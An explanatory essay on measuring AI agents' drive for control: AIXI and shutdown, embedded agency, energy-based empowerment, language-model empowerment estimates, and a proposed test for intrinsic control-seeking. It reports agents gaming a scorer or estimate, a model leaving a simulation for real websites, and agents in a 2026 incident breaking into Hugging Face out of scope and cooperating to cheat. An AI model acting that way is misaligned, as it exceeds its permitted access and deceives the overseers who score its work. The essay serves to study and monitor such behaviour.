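AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts, but the computer it runs on is not part of the model. The formalism represents death only indirectly. Leike and Hutter allow environments that stop producing percepts, and mention the agent's death as one way to interpret this; rewards that never arrive count as zero.

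AIXI receives a reward of 0 after death, which is the worst possible reward on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so it has a reason to stay alive. If a designer subtracted 1 from every reward during the interaction, that reason would disappear. An agent that had expected 0.4 per step would now expect −0.6, and could raise that to 0 by ending the interaction. The change would not affect an empowerment maximiser, because death leaves it with zero empowerment on either scale.

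Self-modification is harder to represent. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now but replaces the agent's program with one that presses a useless button forever. AIXI assumes it will still choose well afterwards, so it can foresee the loss only by inferring that its later choices will have no effect. It can't learn this by making the mistake, because AIXI would no longer be running to update its beliefs.

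Meulemans and colleagues replace this separation with what they call embedded agency. Their agent forms beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the environment together with the agent's own policy and learning. An event in such a universe can change what the agent expects itself to do, and any model of shutdown or tampering must allow for this. But an agent that can predict its shutdown might still allow or prevent it, depending on its objective.

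Embedding an agent in its world also makes control harder to define. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and an exact copy each choose whether to cooperate, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect, since defecting gets it more whatever the copy does. The embedded agent, which treats its choice as evidence about the copy's, expects 0.6 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

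If an agent has no causal influence on an exact copy of itself, its empowerment over the copy's choice is zero. But if the two always make the same choice between two equally likely options, their choices share 1 bit of mutual information. An embedded agent that calculated empowerment from its joint model would count that bit as control, unless it used the probabilities that apply when its action is set by intervention. The problem also arises without exact copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always produces some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, because universes containing similar agents have shorter descriptions.

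They consider embedded agents a good theoretical model for current AI systems, whose underlying networks also predict actions and observations together. But they acknowledge that developers usually use such a predictor only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then changes the policy without using predictions of the future.

### What control costs

Real agents need at least energy to exert control. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring empowerment per joule, which is an agent's empowerment over a fixed horizon divided by the energy it is expected to use. They also propose measuring learning by the number of new bits about the environment that the agent retains per joule.

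The learning measure has a physical limit. At room temperature, an agent that reuses its memory can retain at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat it gives off, which is far beyond current hardware. This limit holds only if all the heat is counted, including any given off in preparing the memory. Takahashi and Hayashi show that an agent supplied with blank memory could copy information into it while giving off almost no heat, because the heat from preparing the memory would be given off elsewhere.

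Accounting rules can also reverse which of two agents counts as having more control. Suppose one agent operates a lamp switch and another operates a machine with 16 settings, and each agent's computer uses 100 joules on standby over the time horizon.

| Device | Empowerment (bits) | Energy for acting (joules) | Bits per joule, acting only | Bits per joule, with standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp switch | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
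| Machine with 16 settings | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.033 |

The switch is more efficient if one counts only the energy used for acting, but the machine is more efficient if one includes standby energy. A measure that ignores standby can also give a higher score to an agent that hardly acts. If pressing a button uses 2 joules and doing nothing uses none, an agent that presses half the time conveys 1 bit per joule. An agent that presses once in a hundred opportunities conveys 0.08 bits per opportunity, but about 4 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report which energy they count, and they describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

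Efficiency would not restrain an agent that seeks control. Two independent machines of the same kind give 8 bits for 40 joules, the same ratio of bits to joules as one machine, so an agent could keep expanding without becoming less efficient. A fixed energy budget would limit the agent, but being efficient doesn't require such a budget.

### Empowerment in language-model agents

Researchers can now estimate a form of empowerment in deployed language models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, studied agents that act by writing text, for example to click on a web page or call a software tool. The quantity they measure, "effective empowerment", is the average mutual information between an agent's action and a later state:

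$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(A; S_{\text{later}} \mid s)\big].$$

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and nearer states are more likely. The actions come from the agent's own policy π, so the result measures actual rather than potential influence.

Empowerment is difficult to estimate from text because different wordings can describe the same state, as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" do. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, uses a pretrained language model to turn each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then learns to distinguish the observation that actually came later from observations in other runs, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

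On text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, EELMA's estimates of effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. When a language model had reworded the observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in the grid world and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced agents' effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and their performance also fell.

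Results in more realistic settings were mixed. Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Setting | Relation between empowerment and task reward |
|---|---|
| GitLab, Reddit and shop administration sites | Strong (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94) |
| Shopping site | None |
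| Airline customer service | Both rise with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits) |
| Retail customer service | Reversed |

Song and colleagues suggest that shopping tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. In retail service, every model passed only 3–7% of the tasks. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence. An agent rewarded for a high estimate could therefore get the reward by writing nonsense. Hayashi and Takahashi's assumption about approximation rules out this failure. On the Reddit site, a Qwen model received a high estimate because in 40% of its runs it left the simulation for external websites, such as the real Reddit. It failed its tasks in those runs.

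Even a perfect estimate of an agent's effective empowerment would not show what the agent wants. Suppose an agent faces two one-way doors, and the outcome is the room it ends up in. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit if it obeys users who ask for each room equally often, and also 1 bit if it chooses by tossing a coin. It is zero if the agent's only task always lies behind the left door. The agent need not value control in any of these cases.

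The same problem affects the experiment closest to power-seeking. Song and colleagues changed the shop administration site so that agents had to find a hidden username and password before they could do their tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative only because of estimation error. A monitoring system could use such jumps to flag when an agent gains access, without needing a list of forbidden actions. But the agent needed the login for its tasks, so its success doesn't show whether it has a drive for control. All the models in the study also date from 2025 or earlier.

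### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how that scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, but expected it to help their research into cheating and were inclined to help one another. One coordinator appeared to lose interest after others found no link between Hugging Face and the programs it had to exploit, though its run may simply have ended. Some agents risked failing their own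 tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that valued its own control above all would be unlikely to do that, although many of the volunteers had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. This behaviour looks more like seeking control as a means than as an end. The break-in alone would not distinguish the two, because stolen credentials are useful both to an agent that wants a passing score and to one that wants access for its own sake. The evidence is limited because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts and did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

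### A test that would separate the explanations

METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Varying the circumstances is also the way to test for an intrinsic drive, and a simulated shop like Song and colleagues' could be used for such tests.

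Suppose an agent earns 100 points for completing a task and can buy access to an administration panel with points. In one version, the panel raises its chance of success from 60% to 80%, so access is worth 20 points. In another, the panel has just as many working controls, but none of them affects the task. The experimenter varies the price and records the highest one the agent pays. Before some runs, the agent is also shown everything the useless panel contains and does. The table gives the highest price each kind of agent should pay, assuming that without this demonstration it sees a 10% chance that the useless panel will help as much as the useful one.

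| What the agent values | Useful panel | Useless panel, no demonstration | Useless panel, after demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Points, and control worth 5 points | 25 | 7 | 5 |
| Points, and learning what the panel contains, worth 5 points | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Only the last column isolates the drive for control. As in the choice between regions with more and less control, an agent that takes access when it is useful or free tells us little about this drive, and one that gives up 2 points for a useless panel may just be hedging.

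Habit is another possible explanation. If logging in usually helped during training, an agent may keep doing it where it doesn't help. To test this, the experimenter can add a panel that looks the same and show the agent that its controls do nothing. An agent that values control should give up more to use the working panel, whereas one that logs in out of habit should give up the same amount for either.

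The test needs many runs because a drive may only rarely affect what the agent does. If the agent doesn't buy the useless panel in any of 300 independent runs, the true rate of buying it is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the model and price tested, and only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as outside it.

The experimenter also has to know whose success the agent cares about. An agent that wants to help other agents, as many did in the Hugging Face incident, might buy a panel that is useless for its own task because it expects the others to need it. The panel therefore has to be useless to them as well, and the agent has to know that.
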